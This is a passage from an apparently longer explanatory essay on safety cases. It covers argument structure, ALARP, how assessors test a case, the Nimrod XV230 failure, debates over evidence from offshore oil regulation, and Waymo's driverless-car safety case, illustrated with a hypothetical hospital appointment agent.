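A widely used definition comes from *SMP12* (2007), a UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) procedure for equipment projects. The safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it covers only the use and setting it names. A case for using the appointment agent in outpatient clinics therefore does not show whether the agent would be safe in the emergency department. MOD separates the safety case, which includes every test result and incident record, from the safety case report, which summarises the case at a given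 time. Reviewers sign the report because nobody can sign off all the evidence.

### The parts of the argument

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that could be false, such as "staff restore wrongly removed bookings before patients miss care". The context defines the claim's terms, including which version of the agent it covers and what counts as missing care. The evidence is the test results and other facts that support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to it. Writers also need assumptions, which they accept without proof, such as that the clinics never close for more than three days in a row.

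This structure goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed how people support conclusions they cannot prove with certainty. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists Toulmin's six elements. Suppose a clerk finds 196 of 200 wrongly removed bookings that colleagues have planted as a test. That result is the data, and the claim is that she will find nearly all the real ones. The warrant, which links the data to the claim, is that planted cases resemble real ones. The backing is the support for the warrant, perhaps that colleagues copied the planted cases from the agent's actual mistakes. "Nearly all" is a qualifier, and a rebuttal would be that she knew about the test and took extra care.

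Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common method, rectangles show claims, which are called "goals". Parallelograms show the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, circles show the evidence, and other symbols mark context and assumptions. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses only the three elements in its name. Both kinds of diagram branch downwards from the main claim until every branch ends in evidence.

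Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires neither notation. Its guide *Safety cases* (2026) tells inspectors to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety, however the operator presents them. A diagram makes a missing link in the argument easier to see, but a large, colourful diagram can also impress people who have not checked the reasoning.

### A weak case and a stronger one

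A weak safety case for the hospital might read: "The appointment agent is safe because a filter is installed and logs are kept." Both could be true while patients lose their scan appointments every week. Nobody knows how many dangerous actions the filter misses, and keeping a log doesn't restore a lost appointment unless someone reads it. The case doesn't identify a hazard, so no test result could contradict it.

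A stronger case makes a narrower claim: "In the outpatient clinics, at up to 1,000 requests a day, errors by the current version of the agent will cause fewer than 40 patients a year to miss a needed appointment, and no reasonably practicable measure would reduce that number further." It then deals with each hazard separately. The figures are invented.

| Hazard | Control | Measured miss rate | What would defeat the claim |
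|---|---|---|---|
| The agent removes a needed booking (twice a day in the trial) | The agent can hide bookings but not erase them, and a clerk reviews hidden future bookings each morning | The clerk missed 4 of 200 planted cases (2%) | The agent hides more than two needed bookings a day, or the clerk misses over 5% of planted cases |
| The agent moves a scan too late (once a week) | The database rejects any move past the latest date the doctor set | 0 of 300 forbidden moves got through | Some bookings have a wrong latest date, or none |
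| The agent merges two patients' records (once a week) | The database rejects a merge unless the patient numbers match | 0 of 300 forbidden merges got through | Two patients share a number |

Two wrong removals a day make 730 a year, and a clerk who misses 2% of them would let about 15 through. But with only 200 tests, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, or 4 to 37 lost bookings a year. The other two hazards together add about one patient a year, even on pessimistic assumptions. The evidence therefore supports a claim of "fewer than 40" but not "fewer than 20".

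The last column gives staff something to watch for. If the agent starts hiding five needed bookings a day after an update, the hospital knows its safety case has failed and can restrict the agent before counting the lost scans. Staff need the logs here too, to count the agent's mistakes.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The hospital's claim that it can reasonably do no more follows a test in British safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually phrase this as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

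The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes the court judgment behind the test. Under that judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only when there is "a gross disproportion between them". A measure that costs slightly more than it saves is therefore still compulsory. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces this to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it? An operator can't refuse a measure because it is unable to afford it, since ONR holds rich and poor operators to the same standard.

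Operators can usually justify how they control a hazard without calculating anything. If the industry has an established method, which ONR calls relevant good practice, they can adopt it or show that an alternative protects people equally well. New kinds of system need a fuller argument, because there may be little established practice to follow.

Suppose the hospital could compare doctors' scan orders with the bookings every week, at a cost of £60,000 a year, and catch 12 of the 15 lost bookings. If it values the harm from each at £2,000, the benefit is £24,000, so the check costs 2.5 times its benefit. There is no settled answer on whether that is grossly disproportionate. ONR cites suggestions by John Locke, a former head of HSE, that for risks to the public the factor should be about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is higher. The hospital could skip the check if the factor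 were two, but not if it were ten.

The miss rate matters just as much. If 37 bookings were lost a year, the benefit would be about £59,000, and the hospital would find it hard to justify refusing the check. If only four were lost, the check would cost about nine times what it saved. ONR accepts calculations like this in support of a reasoned argument, but never as the whole argument.

The test is in dispute. Nail (2025) recalls in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that in 2011 the UK's highest court heard the view that gross disproportion was "an unjustified gloss" on what the law says. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports a complaint that ALARP increasingly means as low as the regulator will permit, which gives operators a reason to do more than the law requires. In March 2026, ministers promised in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* to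 define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry.

### How an assessor tests the case

Offshore oil and gas operators have had to submit safety cases since the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes how specialists in subjects from control instruments to human factors review each safety case against the regulations. The UK Ministry of Defence splits outside review between an independent safety auditor, who examines whether the project team followed its process, and an independent safety assessor, who examines whether the results are reasonable.

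An assessor of the hospital's case would probably start by looking for hazards missing from the table. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but an assessor can ask how the writers made it, whether receptionists took part and what has gone wrong elsewhere. In Hawkins's worked example of an insulin pump, the developers list three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals a fourth, allergic reactions to the materials. ONR also expects a case to cover shutdown and maintenance, but the hospital's table leaves out mornings when the clerk is ill.

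The assessor then checks whether the evidence supports the claim as worded. The 300 rejected moves show that the database enforces the latest date, but not that doctors enter the right one. An argument about the quality of the process can also take up space needed for the argument about risk. Hawkins recommends separating the two, so that staff qualifications, for example, appear only where they give a reason to trust a particular piece of evidence.

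The controls may depend on each other. Two of the hospital's three controls are rules in the same database, so one faulty upgrade could switch off both. Testing each control separately would not reveal this common-cause failure. ONR asks operators to identify such dependencies, including shared power and communications. The assessor's independence also matters, as Gujarat's factory audits showed.

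Some doubts will remain, and ONR wants operators to state them openly. Its inspectors watch for a "good news culture", in which writers play down difficulties or put off easy fixes to a plan with no firm dates. Hawkins gives developers five ways to deal with a doubt. They can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons for trusting the disputed evidence, specify what operators must do, or monitor for the problem once the system is in use. The pump's developers answer the worry that users might modify it with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. They rely on training and audits in case users ignore the instructions, though some of these can produce evidence only after patients start using the pump.

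A case can also describe a system that has since changed. The clerk may have reviewed hidden bookings every morning during the trial, but only on Fridays once the novelty wore off. ONR's earlier guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), told inspectors to check that operators could trace each requirement from the case to the plant. This is easier if the people doing the work can read the case. Thompson and Taylor doubt that a document of 800 to 1,000 pages can serve both the regulator's specialists and the crew of a platform.

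Finally, an assessor asks what will trigger an update to the safety case. ONR expects a full review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years, and an update whenever the operator modifies the plant. Offshore, acceptance lasts for the life of the installation, and once a case is accepted the regulator can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow it. Neither arrangement would suit an AI agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months. Since the hospital's claim covers only the current version, the team should test each new model on the 200 planted cases before it handles live bookings.

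### Prescribing the steps instead

Safety cases belong to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the company shows how it has met that goal, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the steps. The best-known prescriptive standard for software is DO-178C, which aviation authorities generally accept for programs aboard aircraft. Engineers assign the software a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do. Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software has to meet 26. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the pump is off, the testers have to show that the valve stays shut when either condition alone is false.

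Prescriptive standards have advantages. An inspector can check 71 objectives without judging an original argument, rival manufacturers face the same demands, and a small company knows what it has to do. Persuasive writing also helps a company less. But DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, and engineers have to establish separately that the requirements are safe. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was unsafe.

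Britain moved towards goal-based regulation after a government committee in the 1970s concluded that detailed rules had not made workplaces safe. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives the committee's two reasons: companies complied without thinking, and rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. The second reason applies strongly to AI. DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can do that for the individual weights of a neural network.

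Goal-based regulation demands more skill, however. Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016) and found that the move to goal-based regulation had sometimes caused confusion. Regulators needed training as much as companies did, and inexperienced writers could produce overcomplicated cases aimed mainly at compliance. Sujan and colleagues concluded that healthcare, where safety management was less mature, might do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable.

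Goal-based regimes also tend to accumulate rules over time. Thompson and Taylor count 17 offshore safety case regulations in the original set and 41 by 2015, and operators now include details of lighting and lavatories in safety cases, which are meant to address major accidents. Thompson and Taylor still want to keep the regime, but with shorter and more focused cases. In March 2026 the British government similarly called nuclear safety cases "excessively detailed", and ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) records site operators' commitment to simplify them.

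In practice the two approaches overlap, because relevant good practice works much like a rule that an operator may break for a good enough reason. This seems sensible for software agents. A regulator could insist on a few cheap, easily checked controls, such as denying the agent permission to erase records, and require an argument for everything else.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the clerk missing three of 20 real mistakes last month. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, colleagues planted all 200 test cases on quiet mornings. This does not show that the clerk's miss rate is high, but it means the tests provide little evidence about busy mornings.

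Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, builds the search for defeaters into the safety case. Writers must record each serious doubt in the argument itself, then refute it, change something in response, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. They aim for a case that is "indefeasible", meaning that they have searched thoroughly and believe no new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the smaller claims to imply the larger one as strictly as possible, so that loose reasoning does not hide doubts about the evidence.

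Suppose the hospital responds to the doubt about quiet mornings by planting another 100 test cases on Mondays, when the clerk is busiest. She misses nine, well over the 5% limit. The hospital then adds a second reviewer on Mondays and tests again. Patients are safer because the hospital looked for a reason to reject the safety case instead of collecting more results from quiet mornings.

Hawkins agrees that developers should look for such challenges but thinks existing notations are good enough. He thinks the timing of the search matters more. In his method, developers stop after each layer of the argument and look for flaws in it while the design is still easy to change. They also record the doubts they refuted so that reviewers can see what they considered. Hawkins demonstrates the method only on the simplified pump and leaves tests on complete systems to later work. No method can stop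 writers from choosing weak doubts that they know they can answer, so he also requires review by people who did not write the case.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

The hospital can measure the clerk's miss rate. Confidence in the whole argument is harder to quantify, but a regulator has to accept or refuse the case, and researchers have proposed ways to calculate how far the evidence justifies accepting it. An analyst typically scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the main claim.

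Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used related theories of uncertainty, and one used a weighted average. For each technique, the researchers looked for a case where it gave an implausible answer, and they found one for nine of the twelve. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

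One of Graydon and Holloway's test cases had 21 hazards. The evidence on one of them was almost certainly inadequate, which should have stopped any approval until someone investigated. The technique still scored the main safety claim at 0.765 out of 1, enough to accept it, because good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079. With another technique, an analyst who had 99.9% confidence that the list of hazards was complete ended up 90% confident that the system was safe. Cutting confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only to 86%.

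Supporters of quantification argue that people reason badly about long chains of uncertain evidence and that a systematic method should be more consistent. They could be right, and a technique that fails on awkward examples might still beat unaided judgement on average, but there was little evidence for this. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students, and another asked 21 safety experts, 13 of whom expected its technique to make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence on whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument and whether low confidence predicts accidents. Their review cannot show whether techniques developed since 2016 work, but anyone proposing a new one could start by testing it on the review's examples.

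A single confidence figure for a whole safety case depends heavily on how its claims are related. Suppose a case rests on 20 claims that must all be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. If no two claims can be false at once, it is zero. Assessors rarely know which assumption is closest to the truth. Littlewood and Povyakalo make the last and most pessimistic one, which avoids false confidence and still guarantees at least 85% for three claims. Their method is useful only for short arguments, because with 20 claims the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

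## What accidents and studies show about safety cases

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet 18 months earlier. They had listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 and classed it as tolerable.

### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

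The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In the executive summary of his 2009 review, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames three design changes by companies that later became part of BAE Systems. Engineers fitted a hot-air duct through a bay beside a fuel tank in about 1969, added more hot ducting in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. On XV230's last flight, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and ignited on the duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher.

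The safety case was supposed to find flaws like these. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, so it was looking for faults in its predecessors' designs. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

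BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, carried both labels. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The project team then settled the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

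Three organisations had handled H73, and none had assessed it properly. They all believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so their checks failed together, much as guardrails with a common weakness do. In November 2004, during the work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but it did not change their belief.

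Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but photographs and recording equipment survived, and American and British accident investigators confirmed the main findings of the RAF's inquiry. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cost-cutting and reorganisation at the ministry, which distracted its staff from keeping aircraft safe.

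### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described a wider culture of "paper safety" in British military aviation. Consultants wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and some had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the consultants' process but not whether their conclusions were right.

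The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had already heard similar complaints. One former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them but change them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger, and he wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major part in writing them. He also agreed with University of York researchers that writers should argue that "the risks are controlled", and point out where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

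The new name alone would change little, but the other proposals address what went wrong with H73. A short list of the worst hazards, each with its current status, would have made the unresolved fire risk hard to overlook.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services and their regulator, rather than industry, to write safety cases, and he wanted the regulator to own them. This is risky unless someone else challenges the regulator's work. He did insist on an independent airworthiness authority, and UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government began creating a military aviation authority within two months.

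### False safety cases and unused ones

A safety case can fail because it is false or because nobody uses it. Suppose the hospital's case for its appointment agent is based on the clerk missing 2% of wrongly hidden bookings. If she actually misses 20%, the case is false, and patients will lose appointments even if everyone follows it. If the 2% is correct but she has stopped reviewing the bookings, the case was sound but the hospital is no longer following it.

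The Nimrod's safety case was both wrong and unused. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Yet reading it would not have saved XV230, because the crews would have read that the fire risk was tolerable. Their knowledge could have helped only earlier, during the hazard assessment.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil for the workplace safety regulator HSE in the 1990s, thinks the Nimrod's kind of problem is the less common one. In *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (2002) he writes, without giving figures, that accidents usually happen because operators fail to meet the standards in their own safety cases. He adds that inspectors found some well-run installations with poor safety cases, and some poor installations with safety cases that made them look better than they were.

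An inspector who compares the safety case with daily practice will notice that the clerk has stopped her reviews. But the inspector would pass a hospital that faithfully follows a safety case whose claims are false. Someone has to test those claims to find the problem, for example by planting more bookings for the clerk to find.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, thinks the problem with safety cases starts with their purpose. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines safety cases in the narrow sense of arguments for why a system is safe. People who write such arguments are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and explain away the rest, and they can find some evidence of safety for almost any system. The bias does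 more harm if they start writing after the design is complete, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix.

Leveson also says that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. She claims that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". If all this is right, regulators who adopt safety cases may become more confident in systems that are no safer than before.

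The point about bias is the strongest part of the argument. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that research has shown a bias-free safety case to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. But an author's bias matters less if a competent opponent reads the safety case. Courts rely on this when they let each side argue its own case. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a reply to Leveson with the same title, says British and Australian offshore regulators emphasise rigorous challenge to counter this bias. The Nimrod's safety case had advisers and reviewers, but nobody who really argued against it.

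Wilkinson agrees that there are few rigorous studies but rejects the offshore claim, noting that Leveson gives no source for it and that published North Sea data do not support it. The comparison is also flawed because oil workers live for weeks on top of large quantities of flammable gas, so their accident rate could exceed that of many other industries however well safety cases worked.

From 2007 to 2009, Norway's offshore industry, which was under what was essentially a safety case regime, had lower rates of fires, collisions, lost control of wells and deaths than the US industry, which was not. These are regulators' figures, cited by Hopkins (2013) in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, a paper for the US Chemical Safety Board. William Reilly, who co-chaired the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, put the death rate in the Gulf of Mexico at five times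 that of the North Sea, according to OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*.

These figures contradict Leveson's claim, but they don't prove the opposite. Norway and the United States differ in many ways besides safety cases, and Norway reported about twice as many injuries, possibly because its companies recorded them more fully.

Leveson prefers a comparison with American nuclear submarines, which the US Navy keeps safe without safety cases of this kind. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs a few classes of submarine, whereas many companies run oil platforms that are nearly all different. Detailed rules are easier to write for similar machines.

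Wilkinson helped build both the British and the Australian offshore regimes, so he has a stake in the dispute. He also complains that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example of a safety case. Defenders of any method can dismiss its failures as bad examples, so defenders of safety cases need to say in advance what a proper one is. Wilkinson's test is whether a competent regulator with the power to stop the activity will challenge the safety case.

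### What changed on British oil platforms

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, made 106 recommendations, including offshore safety cases. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different minister in April 1991, and HSE set up a new Offshore Safety Division at the same time (Barrell, 1992). The safety case regulations came into force in 1993. From the end of November 1995, no installation could operate in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

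Operators had to show that they could manage safety and that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE's inspectors sent back their objections in writing. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that by March 1995 the inspectors had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before their safety cases could be accepted and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded with new equipment, better analysis of hazards and more fire protection on escape routes.

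Some companies found serious dangers before HSE had read their safety cases. Wilkinson's 2002 paper describes an operator that discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Another company moved its living quarters to a separate structure, joined to the rest of the platform by a 70-metre bridge.

The method could also produce bad arguments. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters, and a numerical risk assessment suggested that nothing needed to change. Experienced engineers disagreed, and the platform got stronger blast walls, better pipe supports and an automatic pressure-release system.

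HSE accepted many of the early safety cases before operators had finished the improvements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* explains that there was too little time to complete them all by the deadline, so HSE often accepted cases on the basis of a programme of future work. The safety of those platforms then depended on operators completing that work.

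HSE estimated the industry's cost of complying with the safety case rules at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. To measure the benefit, it looked at operators' own calculations for 13 installations, which implied that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. These figures were predictions, and HSE warned that the rules were probably not the only reason for the improvements.

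HSE's evaluation also included a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% of whom felt more confident that companies were managing risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. In O'Neill's terms, this measures trust rather than trustworthiness. More than one in five respondents wrongly believed that HSE produced the safety cases, so some of that confidence may have been misplaced.

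### Why accident counts prove so little

The Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in the North Sea in 1980, killing 123 people, and Piper Alpha exploded there eight years later. Hopkins found no comparable loss of life in British or Norwegian waters since then, as of 2013, but he considers these numbers too small to rely on.

A rough calculation supports him. Britain's regulations took effect in 1993, after 13 of the 34 years from 1980 to 2013. If the danger had stayed the same and the two disasters had struck at random, the chance of both falling in the first 13 years would be (13/34)², or about 15%. The pattern is less surprising than that figure suggests, because Piper Alpha prompted the regulations and so had to come before them.

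A later disaster would prove little either. Suppose safety cases halve an industry's rate of disasters, from an average of one every 10 years to one every 20. There would still be a 63% chance of at least one disaster in the next 20 years. The chance of having none would rise only from about 14% to 37%, so 20 years without a disaster would be weak evidence that safety cases worked.

Events that happen more often than disasters give better statistics, but they are useful here only if they are related to disasters. After Deepwater Horizon, the European Commission estimated that Britain's regime had halved the risk of a major accident, basing this on a halving of injury and death rates. Hopkins calls this estimate weak. Injury rates mostly reflect everyday hazards, and companies that suffer disasters have often had very few injuries beforehand.

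Hopkins prefers data on unintended releases of oil and gas, because a release can lead directly to an explosion. The number of more serious releases in British waters fell by at least half after 1992, but had levelled off by about 2006. This decline is the best evidence in the accident record that the danger decreased.

It still does not identify the cause. Companies made large physical changes after Piper Alpha, many of them before the safety case rules existed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, they had installed only ten subsea isolation systems, which can shut off a pipeline on the seabed, in the North Sea before the disaster, and they added 57 afterwards for more than £250 million. These systems mainly limit a disaster by cutting off its fuel, and they make a platform safer whether or not it has a safety case. In HSE's survey of 21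 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report.

It is also hard to tell whether safety cases have reduced accidents on railways and at chemical plants. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which serious British train accidents kept falling steadily while the industry was being privatised and adopting safety cases. That could mean safety cases made no difference, or that they prevented privatisation from making things worse. A 2006 report for HSE found no direct evidence that safety reports for chemical plants were reducing the risk of major accidents, but noted that such accidents are too rare for any to be expected.

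### The regulator's part

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed bringing safety cases to American waters after Deepwater Horizon. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Steinzor (2011) pointed out that the United States had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for roughly every 60. She thought that even a minimally effective regime would need far more inspectors and that Congress was unlikely to fund them. She also cited a British study that found alarming neglect of safety equipment on North Sea installations nearly two decades after Piper Alpha.

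Steinzor further objected that British safety cases are confidential. Outsiders cannot check them, so the public depends entirely on the regulator's diligence.

Steinzor largely agrees with defenders of safety cases that a strong regulator is needed. Wilkinson criticises Leveson for paying too little attention to the regulator, and Hopkins writes that many operators analyse their hazards properly only when a competent, independent and well-funded regulator is watching. Where no such regulator exists, Steinzor would not adopt safety cases, while Hopkins argues that the remaining cost of a safety case is small for companies already doing the analysis that American rules require.

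A weak regulator is probably a smaller problem under prescriptive rules, which are less demanding for inspectors to enforce. An overstretched regulator may accept a safety case because it looks thorough, as the Nimrod's reviewers did.

### What the research reviews found

Researchers have tried several times to assemble the evidence on safety cases. The most direct attempt was a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who asked what it would mean for safety cases to "work". According to Habli and colleagues, the report drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Rinehart and colleagues collected seven claims about safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they make certification more efficient. But little of the literature was systematic empirical work, and people who have spent years writing safety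 cases are likely to think them worthwhile.

An earlier British review, by the consultancy Vectra in 2003, has the same limitation. It examined the perceived benefits and disadvantages of offshore safety cases. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

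Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without evidence that they worked better than other forms of regulation. Regulators certify airliners without requiring safety cases, and the accident rate is extremely low. This does not show that safety cases are unnecessary elsewhere, because aviation's detailed rules have had time to improve through decades of experience with similar machines and thorough accident investigations.

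Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they have little reason to understate the evidence in its favour. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

The alternatives to safety cases have not passed a stricter test. Wilkinson recalls that detailed rules for power presses, combined with active enforcement, were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, but he doubts that anyone ever studied which part of the system was responsible. If regulators rejected every safety method that lacks controlled evidence, they would have to reject most of the ones they use.

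### Comparisons that could tell more

Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software in which engineers would use either a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, or the documents that the prescriptive standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would interview, survey and observe the engineers to find out how well they understood the ways software could contribute to an accident. The researchers would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

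The benefit of a more rigorous safety argument might depend on the system. It might make very little difference for the wheel brakes of an ordinary piloted airliner. It might reduce the number of incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport, because engineers have less experience to draw on. Habli and colleagues also suggest that too much mathematical notation could do harm by making the argument harder for others to follow.

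Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would pay to certify the same system three ways. A cheaper experiment could use a design whose flaws investigators already know, such as a disguised version of the Nimrod's fuel system. Several teams would examine it using different methods on the same budget, and researchers would count the serious hazards each team found. This would show whether writing a safety case helps people notice danger. It would show less about whether they report what they notice, because the teams would have no contract to protect and no deadline for putting the aircraft into service.

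Regulators could study those pressures by introducing safety cases in stages. If they chose at random which sites had to submit first, researchers could compare gas leaks or other warning signs at those sites and at sites still waiting. Companies with several sites might apply what they learned to all of them, which would make the effect look smaller than it was, so randomising whole companies would be better. HSE's transition between 1993 and 1995 would have been a good opportunity. California's random safety inspections show that a regulator can run such a comparison as part of its ordinary work.

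## Driverless cars: safety cases compared with road results

Driverless cars are the best available test of whether a safety case for an autonomous system reaches the right conclusion. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. It has a safety case, and an outside auditor has examined how the company manages it. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also voluntarily publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities.

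Waymo runs all its cars under a safety case, so there is no fleet without one to compare them with. The crash data can therefore show whether the cars are as safe as the company argued, but not whether writing the safety case made them safer.

### How Waymo argues that its cars are safe

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's method for building a safety case. The main claim is that the whole taxi service, including dispatch and the remote staff who advise cars in confusing situations, has an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo sorts hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the car's hardware and software, such as a sensor that fails. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as turning across oncoming traffic. Operational hazards come from running the fleet, such as letting a passenger out in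 a dangerous place.

For each class, the company sets acceptance criteria for how low the risk must be and chooses measurements to check them. The criteria for driving behaviour cover how badly a crash could hurt someone and whether the car started the conflict or was responding to another road user's mistake. Without that distinction, the company could miss that a car with a low overall crash rate causes most of its own crashes.

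Waymo then reviews the argument from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up, and checks that staff do what the case describes. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge Nancy Leveson's worry that safety cases collect only favourable information, and hope that publishing the approach will help counter it. Publishing can do so only partly, because theirs is "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders cannot see the thresholds or the test results, so they cannot challenge them as an offshore inspector could.

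The engineering standard that Waymo follows defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts". In practice, Waymo applies those concepts itself before it releases new software. Laux and colleagues objected to much the same arrangement in the EU's AI Act.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to Waymo, the auditors read its policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, interviewed employees, and checked that the company applies the policies consistently. They also spent several days on site watching remote assistance work. They concluded that the safety case programme follows a best-practice guide from an industry consortium and satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases.

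Auditing the process behind a safety case is different from certifying the car. ISO 15026-2 sets out what a safety case must contain and how to structure it, but not how safe the system must be. Suppose Waymo claims that its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes. A process auditor would check that someone had written the claim down, attached evidence and had a colleague review it. To certify the car on this point, the auditor would have to send it towards hundreds of closed lanes with different layouts and count how often it drove in.

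Auditing the process can still expose serious failures. The Nimrod's advisers signed off reports they had not read, which a few interviews might have revealed. But Waymo could pass the same audit even if its list of hazards was incomplete or a threshold was too lenient.

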